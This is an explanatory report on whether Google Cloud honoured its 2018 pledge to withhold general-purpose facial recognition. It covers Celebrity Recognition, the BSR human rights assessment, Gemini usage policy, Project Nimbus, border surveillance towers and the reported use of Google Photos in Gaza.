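# Whether Google Cloud kept its 2018 pledge to withhold general-purpose facial recognition

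## What Google Cloud promised in December 2018

Google Cloud is the part of Google that rents computing power and ready-made software to other organisations. Much of that software comes as APIs (application programming interfaces), services that a customer's program calls over the internet. For example, the program might send a photograph and get back a description of it. On 13 December 2018 Kent Walker, Google's head of global affairs, wrote on Google's blog that the cloud business "has chosen not to offer general-purpose facial recognition APIs before working through" technology and policy questions, which he called important but did not list.

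Civil rights groups and much of the press took the pledge to mean that Google would stay out of face surveillance. But in 2019 Google Cloud released Celebrity Recognition, a restricted service that identified actors and athletes by their faces. Whether Google Cloud kept its pledge therefore depends on exactly what Walker ruled out.

Walker made the statement in the second-to-last paragraph of a post, the only place the post discusses facial recognition. Google was hosting a summit in Bangkok with a United Nations commission, and most of the post is about diabetic retinopathy, a complication of diabetes that can cause blindness, and a research project with a Thai hospital on using AI to screen for it. Walker then turned to research grants for Asia and the Pacific. He later gave facial recognition as one example of Google's care in developing AI. He wrote that it could help find missing persons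 but was also open to abuse, and that "unlike some other companies" Google Cloud was withholding a general-purpose version.

### How facial recognition works

A facial recognition system first uses software called a detector to find a face in the picture. It then usually crops the face and shrinks it to a small square, sometimes only 112 pixels on a side. Next, a neural network turns the square into a list of numbers called a template. Developers train the network to produce similar templates from photographs of the same person and dissimilar ones from photographs of different people. Third, fairly simple code compares the new template with one or more stored templates and gives each pair a similarity score. The National Academies' *Facial Recognition Technology* (2024) describes these three steps in detail. Fourth, according to MITRE (2021), a non-profit that does research for the US government,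 the system compares the score with a threshold that the user selects. A pair that scores above the threshold counts as a match.

Raising the threshold reduces false matches but misses more true ones. The similarity score is not a probability. Each developer has its own scale (0 to 1 is common, but one runs from 0 to 19,000), and the National Academies point out that no standard fixes what a given score means.

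In 2018, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) used Rekognition, Amazon's facial recognition service, to compare members of Congress with a database of arrest photographs. Rekognition falsely matched 28 members. Amazon replied that the ACLU had left the threshold at its default. Amazon's own test, run at the 99 percent threshold its documentation recommended and on a collection 30 times larger, produced no misidentifications, according to Abril (2019), in *Coalition Pressures Amazon, Microsoft, and Google to Keep Facial Recognition Surveillance Away*. Both accounts can be true because the threshold affects the results. A company that sells recognition as an API can recommend a threshold, but the customer picks it. According to the National Academies, police usually use no threshold in criminal investigations. The software returns a ranked list of the most similar faces, whether or not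 the right person is in the database, and an officer judges them.

Several different tasks use parts of this chain:

- **Detection** stops after the first step. It establishes that a face is present and where, but not whose it is.
- **Verification** compares a face with one claimed identity, as when a phone unlocks for its owner.
- **Identification** searches a database of many people for the face in the picture.

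Some software also estimates a person's age, sex or mood. The National Academies distinguish this analysis from recognition because it works on a single image, while recognition always compares two. The Congressional Research Service's *Facial Recognition Technology* (2026) found no universally accepted definition, and it cites a 2021 report by the US government's auditors that counted detection and analysis as facial recognition too. Under that broader definition, Walker's words would cover even a service that only counts the faces in a crowd. The rest of this report uses the ordinary technical definition, under which they cover only services that match one face with another.

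### What the wording covers

Walker's pledge applied only to Google Cloud, so it did not conflict with the face matching that other parts of the group were already doing. Nest, the group's home-device business, announced a security camera in 2017 that recognised people whom the owner had tagged in an app and, according to the Los Angeles Times (2017), did not try to recognise anyone else. A few months later Nest added Google's facial recognition to a doorbell (Liedtke, 2017, *Nest Labs adds doorbell that can recognize familiar faces*). Google Photos does much the same with a user's own pictures. Its software finds the faces, builds a numerical model of each one and groups the photographs that seem to show the same person, whom the user can then name (Google, *Face Groups retention policy*).

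The verb is also weaker than many readers assumed. "Has chosen not to" describes a decision Google had already made, and a company can revise a decision more easily than it can take back a promise. 9to5Google observed at the time that Google did not offer facial recognition technology and that the absence was deliberate, so the announcement did not withdraw any existing product. The statement was still a promise of sorts, since the choice applied until a condition was met. But Walker did not write that Google Cloud would never sell such a service, or even that it would not sell one in the next year.

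The scope of the pledge depends mostly on the term "general-purpose", which Walker did not define. Google's AI Principles, the rules for its AI work published in June 2018, may indicate what he meant. They list factors that Google would consider when judging how people might use a technology, including whether Google itself was "providing general-purpose tools, integrating tools for customers, or developing custom solutions". In that usage, a general-purpose tool is one that Google offers for customers to apply as they see fit, rather than one built for a particular job. The principles were not written about facial recognition, so this is only suggestive. If Walker did mean the term in this sense, the pledge would not cover a recognition system that Google Cloud built to order for one customer, even a police force.

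"General-purpose facial recognition" can reasonably be taken to mean a service that lets customers match faces against people they choose, for purposes they choose. Rekognition fits this definition well, since customers supplied the faces to search. BSR's *Google Celebrity Recognition API Human Rights Assessment* (2019), which Google paid for, describes a database of celebrities that Google itself would manage, so Celebrity Recognition is a poor fit.

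The pledge also had a condition, "before working through" the questions. Walker did not list the questions, set a deadline, or say who would decide that the work was done. "Working through" is also a looser test than "resolving", because a company could work through a question and conclude that nobody has a good answer to it.

Google repeated the decision a week later in a progress report on the AI Principles. The company had carried out more than 100 internal reviews of products and deals. In a small number of cases, "like a general-purpose facial recognition API", it had decided to hold off, on the same condition. A team of specialists made the first assessment in such reviews, experts from across the parent company Alphabet advised, and a council of senior executives took the hardest cases. Google planned to add an outside advisory group to complement this process, not replace it. Google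 itself would therefore likely decide when the questions were settled, and it did not promise in either post to tell anyone when it had.

### Amazon, Microsoft and Project Maven

Walker did not name the "other companies", but Amazon was the obvious one. In May 2018 the ACLU had published emails between Amazon staff and local police, obtained through freedom of information requests. ACLU's *Emails Show How Amazon Is Selling Facial Recognition System to Law Enforcement* reports that the city of Orlando was using Amazon's Rekognition to search for people in surveillance camera footage. In Oregon, the Washington County sheriff's office had built an app that let deputies check any image against 300,000 faces. Amazon replied that customers had to obey the law and use the service responsibly, and that it suspended those who abused it, according to BloombergQuint's *Amazon’s AI Facial Recognition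 for Police Draws Ire of ACLU*. On 12 December, the day before Walker's post, Amazon told the New York City Council that it provided Rekognition to a variety of government agencies.

Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, called for government regulation of facial recognition in July 2018 (Vanian, 2018, *Microsoft President*). On 6 December, in Microsoft's *Facial recognition*, he urged governments to start passing laws in 2019, including a rule that police should generally need a court order before using the technology to follow a particular person through public places. He also announced six principles for Microsoft's own conduct, including a commitment not to deploy facial recognition where the company believed it would put democratic freedoms at risk. Microsoft kept selling the technology in the meantime, and Smith praised what customers were doing with it. The trade publication Biometric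 Update's *Google Cloud pauses facial recognition offering to work out responsible use challenges* placed Google nearer to Microsoft than to Amazon. That is a fair description of Google's tone, but of the three companies, only Google had pledged to withhold general-purpose facial recognition.

Google also had internal reasons for the pledge. It had been helping the US Department of Defense analyse drone footage under Project Maven. In April 2018 thousands of employees signed a petition against the work, and dozens resigned the following month, according to *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence* (Kelleher, 2018). Google let the contract lapse and in June issued its AI Principles, which said it would not pursue technologies that gather or use information "for surveillance violating internationally accepted norms". That rule was stronger than the December pledge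 in two respects, because it covered the whole company and had no end point. Its weakness was that Google did not specify which norms it meant or which kinds of surveillance would violate them. Google also said in the principles that it would continue to work with governments and the military in many other areas.

### How people read it

The ACLU responded the same day, saying that Google "has not, and will not, sell a facial recognition surveillance product" while the dangers of the technology remain unaddressed. In its statement, the ACLU (2018) credited Google with a moral compass and called the move a strong first step. It also changed the pledge by referring to Google instead of Google Cloud, describing a reported choice as a promise, and replacing the unnamed questions with dangers. Finally, it replaced "general-purpose API" with "surveillance product", which would cover a custom system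 for a police force but might not cover a general matching service sold to photo archives.

A month later, on 15 January 2019, a coalition of more than 85 groups wrote to all three companies. The letter to Google, which Human Rights Watch (2019) published, repeated the ACLU's version of the pledge but left out the word "surveillance", so that Google now appeared to have ruled out any "facial recognition product" until the dangers were addressed. The groups welcomed this and asked Google to commit fully to not releasing a facial recognition product that governments could use. They also argued that the dangers could be fully addressed only if governments stopped using the technology. By that standard, Google's condition would not be met while any government used face surveillance, which is plainly not what Walker had written. The coalition seems to have known this, since it asked for a further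 commitment. Shankar Narayan of the ACLU of Washington told MuckRock (*ACLU leads coalition urging limits on use of facial recognition*) that he saw the Google and Microsoft statements as inadequate but still a sign of progress. The groups nevertheless used the pledge in their campaign, citing it in the letter to Amazon (ACLU, 2019) as evidence that a competitor could behave better.

Press coverage varied in accuracy. Engadget's *Google pledges to hold off on selling facial recognition technology* (2018) left both "Cloud" and "general-purpose" out of its headline. ITPro's *Google Cloud says it won't sell general facial recognition software* kept both ideas but said Google would wait until the law had dealt with privacy and data protection, a condition Walker never set. Bloomberg (2018) was the most exact, reporting that the cloud business would not sell "a general type" of the software. It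 also identified two large gaps in the pledge, which did not specify which questions Google wanted answered or whether the military or the police would remain off-limits as customers. Common Dreams (2019) reasonably concluded from the first gap that the pause would last until the dangers had been reduced "to a degree that satisfies the company's decision-makers".

### Three readings of the pledge

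These reactions, set beside the text, leave three versions of the pledge against which to test what Google Cloud did afterwards.

On the narrow reading, Google Cloud pledged not to sell a facial recognition API that customers could use to search for anyone they chose. A service like Rekognition would break that pledge. The broad reading rules out any Google Cloud service that identifies people by their faces, even if it recognizes only a few people and is open only to selected customers. Celebrity Recognition would break the pledge on this reading. A third reading, based on purpose, would allow harmless uses of face matching but forbid Google Cloud to help anyone surveil a population. A contract could then break the pledge without involving face matching, for instance if a border agency used Google's software to detect people and vehicles on camera.

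The text supports the narrow reading. The pledge restricts a type of product without mentioning customers or uses, and Google's rule on surveillance was in its AI Principles. The broad reading would make "general-purpose" redundant, yet Google used the word again a week later, when it described the decision as the result of reviewing a particular kind of product. The reading by purpose is stronger than the broad one, because Walker introduced the pledge with a sentence about avoiding abuse and harmful outcomes, and surveillance was the main abuse under discussion at the time. However, that sentence gave his reason for the restriction and didn't define what it covered.

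Even on the narrow reading, Walker's wording leaves it unclear whether a verification service, which checks a face against a single claimed identity, counts as general-purpose facial recognition. The pledge was also conditional, so launching a service like Rekognition would break it only if Google had not yet worked through its questions, and outsiders would have had no way to check whether it had.

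## Celebrity Recognition, the restricted product of 2019 to 2025

On 30 October 2019, ten months after the pledge, Google Cloud announced Celebrity Recognition, a service that identified celebrities by their faces. It was an extra feature of two existing products, the Vision API for images and the Video Intelligence API for film and video. Product managers Barnes and Schwartz (2019) wrote in *Celebrity Recognition now available to approved media & entertainment customers* that video is almost unsearchable until someone has tagged it, which is slow and expensive. Google's software could already find a city street or a railway crossing in footage, and approved customers could now also search for well-known actors and athletes.

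Celebrity Recognition identified people by their faces, and Google did not hide this. In its *AI Principles 2020 Progress update* (2020), the case study on the product is titled "Celebrity Facial Recognition".

### How the service worked

A customer searched a still image by sending an ordinary face detection request with one extra setting. According to Google Cloud's *Celebrity recognition*, the Vision API then compared the faces it found with a gallery compiled by Google. For each match it returned the person's name, the position of the face in the image, and an identifier from the Knowledge Graph, Google's database of people, places and things.

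The video version also tracked each face over time. Google Cloud's *Recognize celebrities* includes a sample result for a clip of about 19.5 seconds. One celebrity is on screen from roughly 1.5 to 3.7 seconds, matched with a confidence score of 0.82. With results like these, a broadcaster could index every scene in which a particular actor appeared.

The extra setting in the image request specified which set of celebrities to search, and the documentation lists only one value for it, Google's built-in set. The setting suggests that Google could have let customers search other sets. A very similar service that searched a gallery supplied by the customer would have been the general-purpose product that Google Cloud had said it was withholding.

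### What the restrictions blocked

The fixed list was the most important restriction. Google had filled it with thousands of people from around the world, using licensed images, and customers could not add anyone, "even for private use". Barnes and Schwartz explained that this was to stop the feature from being expanded "to behave more generally". Otherwise a customer could have uploaded photographs of its employees, or of people at a protest, and searched for them. Even a customer who broke the contract would have got names only for people Google had chosen.

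Google also reviewed each customer by hand before granting access. An applicant had to be an established media or entertainment company, or a partner of one, with a use that Google approved. Applicants filled in a form with their company's name, a work email address and a cloud project ID, and stated whether they were working for another media company. Approval covered only that project.

This was stricter than rivals' practice at the time. VentureBeat reported at the launch that Amazon told customers to use its celebrity detection only where they expected a known celebrity to appear, but did not review customers first. Microsoft said its generally available service could recognise a million people, including politicians and business figures. IBM had retired its version in April 2018. Microsoft later restricted its feature to customers who worked directly with a Microsoft account team, and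 to uses they had registered.

Another rule limited the service to professionally made material such as films, television programmes and sporting events, which excluded security camera footage and videos that people had posted online. But the rule relied on customers to follow it. The image service accepted any picture a customer sent or linked to, and Google's documentation describes no check on who had taken it.

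Google Cloud's *Service Specific Terms*, in the version of 13 January 2020, made these limits part of the contract. Customers could use the feature only with professionally filmed content that they owned or had adequate consent to use. They could not use it for any surveillance purpose or on people who were not celebrities. Google presumably meant the last rule to forbid attempts to identify such people, which the fixed list already made very difficult. Nobody could have obeyed the rule literally, because the software had to compare a face with the list to find out that the person was not on it. The surveillance ban added protection for the people on the list. A studio could not, for example, use the service to track where an actor had been.

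That clause did not define surveillance or give Google a right to inspect what customers were doing. A neighbouring clause, which barred customers from using Google's AI services to build competing ones, did require them to help Google confirm that they were complying.

Celebrities could fill in a form to have themselves removed from both the image and video services, but this helped only those who knew the service existed. Barnes and Schwartz did not name anyone on the list, so an actor who read the announcement would not have learned whether the list included them. A separate form let anyone report suspected misuse.

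### Who counted as a celebrity

Google defined "celebrity" in two ways. The launch post described celebrities, "among other criteria", as actors or athletes who made their primary living by voluntarily appearing on television or in films. The contract covered anyone "whose primary profession involves voluntarily being the subject of public media attention". VentureBeat quoted the contract's wider wording on launch day, so Google did not broaden the definition afterwards.

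The contract's wording would cover musicians, newsreaders and online influencers, and probably many politicians. It might also cover a full-time campaigner who gives interviews for a living. Of these groups, face identification is most dangerous for politicians and campaigners, because a government may want to know where they have been and whom they have met.

In practice, Google's list of recognizable people limited the effect of the contract's wider definition. A customer could search for a senator without breaking that part of the contract, but would get no name back unless Google had added the senator to the list. Only Google could have taken advantage of the wider definition, by adding politicians to the list, which required no change to the contract.

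Neither definition mentions age. A child actor could meet both of them, and children were one of the first concerns that BSR raised.

### BSR's assessment

BSR assessed the product while Google was developing it, and published an executive summary in October 2019. It based its method on the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, the main international standard for how companies should find and deal with harm they may cause. The method included consulting people the product might affect, talking to independent experts, and paying particular attention to vulnerable groups. BSR did not list in the summary whom it consulted. Its staff worked alongside Google's product team, which changed the design on their advice.

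BSR's first concern was that there is no agreed definition of a celebrity, so a company might include children in its database, deliberately or by accident. It also worried about consent, because several companies may hold records of what an actor has agreed to, and someone could be added to the database against their will. Under BSR's standard for informed consent, people should be able to take part in the decision and understand the risks. BSR nevertheless recommended an opt-out, which does not meet that standard because people who have never heard of the service stay in the database. It seems to have treated the choice of a public career as a partial substitute for consent, since it argued that a narrow definition of celebrity would respect the principle of informed consent.

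BSR pointed out that celebrities face harassment and hate speech on a far larger scale than most private individuals, and that labelled images of them could help someone produce fake or hateful material. It thought that mainstream film might carry considerably less risk than news, user-generated video or closed-circuit television. Google's rule on professional content excluded user-generated video and closed-circuit television, but it did not clearly exclude news, which professionals film.

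BSR made five main recommendations, and Google accepted at least four. *Google's Human Rights by Design* (Allison-Hope, Darnton and Lee, 2019) reported that before the launch Google had adopted restrictive contract terms, a limited definition of celebrity, an opt-out and a vetting process for customers. The contract terms covered less than BSR had suggested. BSR wanted them to address copyright, hate speech, child rights, surveillance and censorship. Of these, the January 2020 clause names only surveillance, although its rule on ownership and consent partly overlaps with copyright. Google planned to rely on its existing general acceptable use policies for cloud customers to cover the rest.

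The fifth recommendation concerned what happened after the sale. BSR noted that Google had "limited insight" into how customers used the service, which made it hard to tell whether they were following the terms. It therefore recommended regular, structured conversations with customers about real uses and possible misuse, along with guidance and training. This was the recommendation most likely to uncover misuse, but it is the only one of the five for which BSR's summary does not record Google's response. Google may well have followed it, though the published record does not show whether it did.

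BSR concluded that the measures together gave Google "a firm basis to reduce risks to human rights". One reason for caution about that conclusion is that Google paid for the assessment, although BSR kept editorial control. Only the summary is public, and it may leave out important material. Google later wrote that the assessment had highlighted the risk of someone repurposing the service for surveillance, yet the summary does not list surveillance among the main risks. BSR also did not review the product's performance data, which Google handled separately. BSR warned that such a product might identify people of some races more accurately than others. Google said in its 2020 update that it had done extensive fairness testing, but gave no results there.

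The assessment was also about how to build this product with less risk. BSR did not discuss the pledge in its summary or ask whether Google Cloud should sell face identification at all.

### Whether it broke the pledge

On the narrow reading, Celebrity Recognition did not break the pledge, because customers could not choose whom to search for and Google had to approve how they used the service. On launch day, 9to5Google's *Google Cloud unveils facial ‘Celebrity Recognition’ API that follows AI Principles* quoted the pledge and described the service as not "general purpose". Frey (2020), writing for Google Cloud in *Taking care of business with Responsible AI*, likewise presented the product as an example of narrowing a service to a specific use instead of offering a general-purpose API.

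The best evidence that Google meant its pledge narrowly from the start comes from its 2020 update. Google wrote that customers in several industries had asked for its facial recognition technology, and that in 2018 it had decided to offer such products in "certain well-defined situations". It called Celebrity Recognition "a first implementation". If that account is right, Google decided to sell some facial recognition in the same year that it pledged to withhold the general-purpose kind. The term "general-purpose" would then have distinguished the products Google was withholding from those it had already decided, or was about to decide, to sell.

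This also makes Walker's post look less forthcoming, because he said what Google Cloud was holding back but did not mention that it might sell something narrower. However, Google published this account two years later, when it had a product to defend, and did not say in which month of 2018 it made the decision.

On the broad reading, which rules out even restricted face identification, the product plainly broke the pledge. Google's only defence would be that the pledge was conditional and that it had worked through the questions by October 2019. It had reviewed the product several times and brought in outside experts. But Barnes and Schwartz did not mention the pledge or claim that Google had met its condition. Allison-Hope and colleagues reported BSR's view that industry standards, public policy and regulation might still be needed to address the risks of celebrity recognition, which suggests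 that the policy questions were not settled.

The answer is less certain if the pledge is read by its purpose, as a promise not to help anyone surveil a population. Google's rules for the product met that standard, since it vetted customers and banned surveillance. Enforcement was the weak point, because an approved customer could have run security footage or paparazzi pictures through the service to work out where an actor had been, and Google might not have noticed. That would have seriously invaded one person's privacy, but it would not have been surveillance of a population, because the service could identify only a few thousand famous people.

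### The case for a narrow product, and the objection

Google argued that it could offer a useful product while controlling the risks. Media companies had huge archives that they could not search, and the people in those archives had mostly chosen to appear on screen. Google's *Respecting rights* described this as building "a product in a sensitive area" and credited BSR's work with changing how the company's managers thought about the problems.

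BSR also pointed out that other companies were already selling celebrity recognition, and that if Google turned away a risky customer, a less careful provider might take the business. This weakens the case for Google staying out of the market altogether, since its absence would not have kept the technology from film studios. But a company could use the same reasoning to justify selling almost anything that a rival sells. BSR instead concluded that the whole industry needed common rules.

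The main objection is that even a careful product helps make buying face identification normal. BSR itself raised a version of this objection, warning that law enforcement agencies are more likely to make demands of media companies once people know the companies can find a particular person in their footage. An agency might want a broadcaster to block or remove material showing a politically active celebrity, or to hand over data about where a celebrity had been. A broadcaster with a searchable archive could no longer reply that nobody had the time to watch ten thousand hours of tape.

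Google's restrictions did little about this problem. They limited what customers could choose to do, but in BSR's example the demand comes from a government and the customer may have no choice. The surveillance ban might give a broadcaster grounds to refuse an informal request, but Google did not explain in the clause what should happen when the request had the force of law. The fixed list kept the danger small, since such a demand could succeed only for people in Google's gallery. BSR had not seen this happen when it described the risk in 2019. The objection is stronger against the broader policy, because Google had called this product a first implementation, implying that others might follow.

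### The shutdown

Google Cloud deprecated Celebrity Recognition on 16 September 2024. It kept the feature running for exactly one more year, then shut it down after almost six years in total. The same dates applied to the feature in the Vision API and, according to Google Cloud's *Video Intelligence API Deprecations*, in the Video Intelligence API, which Google Cloud is now retiring as a whole.

Google told users when Celebrity Recognition would stop working, but gave no reason in either notice and does not appear to have given one anywhere else. It also named no replacement, though it recommended another of its services to customers of OCR On-Prem, a product for reading text in images that Google Cloud retired on the same day.

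## What Google Cloud's services do with faces now

Google Cloud still sells software that finds faces, but it does not appear to have sold any of its own that identifies them since it shut down Celebrity Recognition in September 2025. The main product is the Vision API. As of August 2026, its documentation page *Detect faces* states that "Specific individual Facial Recognition is not supported."

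For each face in a picture, the Vision API returns a box showing where the face is, the positions of features such as the eyes, nose and mouth, and ratings for joy, sorrow, anger and surprise. It can also report whether the person is wearing something on their head. Each rating is a phrase on a five-step scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely". The service returns up to ten faces per picture unless the customer sets a different limit.

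Elivanova (2025), in *Privacy in Responsible AI*, compared the face services of Amazon, Microsoft and Google. She found that Google offered face detection in the Vision API and in ML Kit, a toolkit for app developers, and that Celebrity Recognition was its only related service that identified anyone. In a Google Cloud forum thread, *How can I implement a facial image classification feature like Google Photo?*, a customer who had cropped the faces out of photographs wanted to group them by person, as Google Photos does. The only reply was that the Vision API did not support this.

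### A shop that wants a name

The Vision API detects faces but does not identify people. If a shop manager sends it a camera frame of someone stealing a bottle, it might return a set of coordinates for the face and rate anger "very unlikely" and surprise "possible". If the same person comes back the next day and the manager sends another frame, the API will return new coordinates, and nothing in the two results will show that they are the same person.

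Celebrity Recognition would not have helped either. Google would have refused to let a shop search security footage with it, and the service recognizes only people on Google's list of celebrities, so it probably could not have identified the thief.

A shop could use Amazon's Rekognition to identify a thief if it already had a named photograph of them. According to Elivanova, anyone with an Amazon cloud account can use the service to compare two faces, search a collection of faces, or estimate a person's age range, gender and emotions. The main exception is the police, whose use of face comparison and search Amazon suspended for a year in June 2020 and then indefinitely in 2021. Other companies build products on Rekognition, such as SnapSoft's *AI based Facial Recognition solution with Amazon Rekognition*, which is listed on Amazon's own marketplace. Microsoft also sells verification and identification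 through its Face API, but only to customers and partners it manages directly, and only for approved uses. Businesses may use it to control entry to a building, spot blocked users or search a media archive, and public bodies may use it to look for missing persons. Microsoft bars US police departments from using it, and bars police everywhere from using it with body-worn or dashboard cameras to identify people in the street. Microsoft has also withdrawn general access to software that classifies emotion, while Google still sells such software.

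The shop could also rent computers from Google and run somebody else's recognition software on them. An engineer on Codementor, a site for programmers, described a design for a face recognition system that one person could build in weeks. The shop's video recorder uploads images to Google's storage service, and open-source models recognize the faces. Small volumes would cost little or nothing, because many Google Cloud products have a free tier. Google supplies the storage and computing power but not the face matching, an arrangement Walker did not mention in his pledge.

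A shop without an engineer could buy facial recognition from a specialist. PrivateID's *Real time Facial Recognition for Google Cloud Platform* advertises a search across many faces in 25 milliseconds. The company also promises that no images leave the user's device, so it is unclear how much of the processing would run on Google's computers. Google has promoted similar firms as customers. The case study *Nodeflux Brings its AI solutions to more customers with Google Cloud* features an Indonesian company. Its face recognition software ranked 25th in one category of a US government test, according to Biometric Update's *Nodeflux’s biometric AI contribution recognized by NIST*. That does not establish that Nodeflux ran its face matching on Google's computers. Google Cloud's *Verihubs* describes another Indonesian firm, which verifies identities for more than 400 brands and handles over 30 million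 requests a month on Google Cloud. Clients use its service to sign up customers, control access and record attendance.

Google is more closely involved when it lists the software for sale. Google Cloud describes its Marketplace as a catalogue of products from Google and its partners, "validated by Google Cloud". The validation covers whether a product works with the customer's Google Cloud set-up. In 2026 the company 1Kosmos began selling its Workforce product there. The product confirms the identity of job applicants and staff by checking documents, matching biometrics and testing that a live person is present, according to Biometric Update's *1Kosmos expands cloud distribution through Google, AWS marketplaces*.

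The shop could not use the 1Kosmos product to identify the thief, because the product checks a claimed identity and the thief has not given one. Walker did not say whether this kind of verification counted as general-purpose facial recognition, so it is unclear whether the pledge covers the product. It is also debatable whether Google "offers" a product that it lists for another company. If the Marketplace listed a service for searching any set of faces, Google could say that it had not built the service, but it would be helping to sell what it had said it was withholding.

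Google seeks business from shops that have cameras. Google Cloud (2025) announced a partnership with Everseen, whose software analyses video from store entry to checkout. Everseen's stated aims, none of which requires identifying shoppers by name, are to reduce waste and "shrink" (stock lost to theft and error) and to improve customer engagement.

Shops can identify people by their faces without using a cloud service for the matching. Biometric Update's *Grocery Outlet stores deploy SAFR facial recognition to ID suspected shoplifters* describes cameras that turn each arriving customer's face into a template and compare it with a watchlist stored in the camera. The system then sends possible matches for a further check. Even a ban on all face matching on Google's computers would not affect a system like this one.

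### Gemini and the Prohibited Use Policy

Google Cloud deprecated the Video Intelligence API on 14 September 2026 and will shut it down on 14 September 2027. It recommends that customers move to Gemini, its family of general AI models. The move makes the pledge harder to check. The older services perform a fixed set of tasks, so Google can state in the documentation that facial recognition is not one of them, but customers can ask Gemini anything about a picture or video, including who is in it.

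A customer could ask Gemini to identify someone in two ways. The customer could ask it to name a famous person, whom the model might know from its training data, or could supply a labelled photograph of an employee, a neighbour or a suspected thief and ask whether the same person appears in another picture. If Gemini reliably did the second, Google Cloud would in effect be selling general-purpose facial recognition, even if it had never built or advertised a product for that purpose. Google does not state in its retirement notice or its usage policy whether Gemini will do either, and it is unclear how often it would. A useful test would use photographs of volunteers who are not famous and count the correct matches, wrong matches and refusals. Testers would have to repeat it for each new model, because later versions might behave differently.

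Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy*, last modified on 17 December 2024, restricts what customers may do with generative AI in the products that refer to it. Google Cloud holds users of Gemini's image features to this policy, and warns that the model may refuse an unsafe request or that a filter may block it. The refusals it describes there are for generating unsafe images, not for identifying a person from their face.

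Two of the rules bear on facial recognition. One forbids generating or distributing content that violates other people's rights, for example by "using personal data or biometrics without legally-required consent". That example applies to the shop only if local law requires consent for face matching. The other rule is stricter. It forbids content that "tracks or monitors people without their consent", whether or not the law requires consent. Since shoplifters are unlikely to agree to be on a watchlist, this rule would seem to prohibit one.

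Google also reserves the right to make exceptions for educational, documentary, scientific or artistic reasons, or "where harms are outweighed by substantial benefits to the public". A police search for a missing child might well qualify, but a government could make the same argument for many kinds of surveillance. Google does not say in the policy who would weigh the harms against the benefits, or promise to announce exceptions.

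One of Google Cloud's customer stories suggests that Google reads the tracking rule narrowly. *Valiance* describes an Indian company whose CivicEye system analyses footage from existing security cameras for public authorities. CivicEye has more than 100 deployments in India, has analysed over 140,000 hours of video, and has logged more than 300,000 incidents. Officers can use Google's AI to search the footage by typing questions in ordinary language. The story does not mention face matching, and an officer could presumably find someone by their clothes or vehicle. It is unlikely that everyone in the footage consented. Google may not regard looking for incidents as monitoring people, or it may think the public benefit justifies an exception.

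These rules are weaker protection than Celebrity Recognition's fixed list, because Google depends on the model to refuse and on customers to obey the policy. Customers are also building more specialised tools with Gemini. Google Cloud says Moii.AI, which analyses security camera footage, plans to use Gemini Pro and Google's processors to train its own models to do this.

### Project Nimbus

In April 2021 the Israeli Finance Ministry announced Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract for Google and Amazon to provide cloud computing to the government, including the defence establishment. The Intercept's *Documents Reveal Advanced AI Tools Google Is Selling to Israel* (2022) is based on training materials from an online portal for Nimbus users. Most of these appeared to be standard materials that Google gives any cloud customer. One presentation promoted the Vision API's ability to detect "Faces,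 facial landmarks, emotions", and demonstrated it on the giant grinning face at the entrance to Luna Park, an amusement park in Sydney. The software rated every example emotion "very unlikely", and gave "Hindu temple" a higher confidence score (74 percent) than "amusement park" (64 percent).

The Intercept reported that Google had limited the Vision API to detecting faces, and did not claim that the API could identify them. Some later accounts blurred the difference between detection and identification. The digital rights group EFF, for example, wrote that Google's cloud services included "AI-enabled face recognition and detection". The trade press was more sceptical, as the title of ID Tech Wire's *Is Google Actually Selling Facial Recognition to Israel?* suggests. Judging by the training materials, Google was not selling Israel a ready-made recognition service.

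The materials also covered AutoML, a Google tool that lets customers train models on their own data. In principle, a customer could label photographs with people's names and train a model to tell those people apart. This would be clumsy because the model would need many pictures of each person and retraining whenever the customer added someone. But customers could download AutoML models and run them offline, where Google could not see how they were used. At a webinar for Nimbus users, someone asked whether the system could detect lies. An engineer joked about being scared to answer, then said that in principle it could. Researchers widely regard such lie detection as junk science, so the exchange is poor evidence of what the software could do, but it suggests that Google's staff did not see custom models as off limits for sensitive uses.

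Google did not respond to The Intercept's request for comment. One employee said the company had "no technical capacity to monitor" what customers did with its services. The Times of Israel had reported that the contract barred Google from shutting down Nimbus or refusing service to particular government offices, so Google might also have been unable to act on what it learned. Davies and Abraham (2025) later reported in *Israel/OPT* that Google and Amazon had accepted "stringent & unorthodox controls" under the contract.

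Google had suggested that its AI Principles applied only to "custom AI work" and not to other people's general use of its products, according to The Intercept's *Google Won't Say Anything About Israel Using Its Photo Software* (2024). On that view, the principles covered systems that Google built to order and the pledge covered one type of ready-made product, so neither would have covered a government that installed its own face matching software on ordinary Google Cloud computers.

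### Cameras on the US border

US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) has been planning to add AI to older surveillance towers in Arizona. The plan covers 50 towers with up to 100 cameras, according to The Intercept's *Google Is Helping the Trump Administration Deploy AI Along the Mexican Border* (2025). Software from IBM and Equitus would detect people and vehicles without a guard watching the screen. The system would start with 100 simultaneous video streams and send key frames and descriptive data to CBP's Google Cloud platform, which would also host the Equitus software.

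In 2020 Thomas Kurian, the head of Google Cloud, assured employees that the company was not working on any immigration enforcement projects at the southern border. Google did not address that assurance when The Intercept asked about the towers. Jim Kelly, an executive at Google's public sector business, replied that Google Cloud was "not on the contract" and that customers could buy its "off-the-shelf compute, storage, and networking products" for their own use. He compared this to using a mobile network. The Intercept called the comparison with off-the-shelf hardware misleading because the system needs a constant connection to Google's infrastructure and Google could easily cut CBP off.

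Kelly reasonably distinguished renting out computers from building a surveillance system. But Google can refuse customers, and it had vetted every user of Celebrity Recognition by hand. The software, as described, detects people without identifying them, so the project conflicts with the pledge only if the pledge is read by its purpose, as a promise not to aid surveillance.

### Google Photos in Gaza

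In March 2024 the New York Times reported that Israeli military intelligence was using facial recognition on Palestinians in Gaza. The programme began as a search for Israeli hostages and expanded to people with ties to Hamas and other militant groups. An extract in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Report reveals Google & Corsight’s technologies role in Israel’s expansive facial recognition* attributes this account to Israeli intelligence officers, military officials and soldiers. It names two tools, Google Photos and one from the Israeli company Corsight.

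An officer told the Times that Corsight's software often struggled with grainy images and with injured or partly hidden faces. Engadget's *Israel’s military reportedly used Google Photos to identify civilians in Gaza* reports that officers therefore also uploaded pictures of known persons of interest to Google Photos. One official said that Google Photos worked better than the alternatives. One officer admitted that the programme had at times wrongly flagged civilians as wanted militants. Israeli forces arrested and beat the poet Mosab Abu Toha after facial recognition picked him out. He said that soldiers later told him it had been a mistake. It is not clear which tool had flagged him. The OECD's *Israeli Military's AI Facial Recognition in Gaza Leads to Civilian Detentions* (2024) classifies the programme as an AI incident because it led to wrongful detentions.

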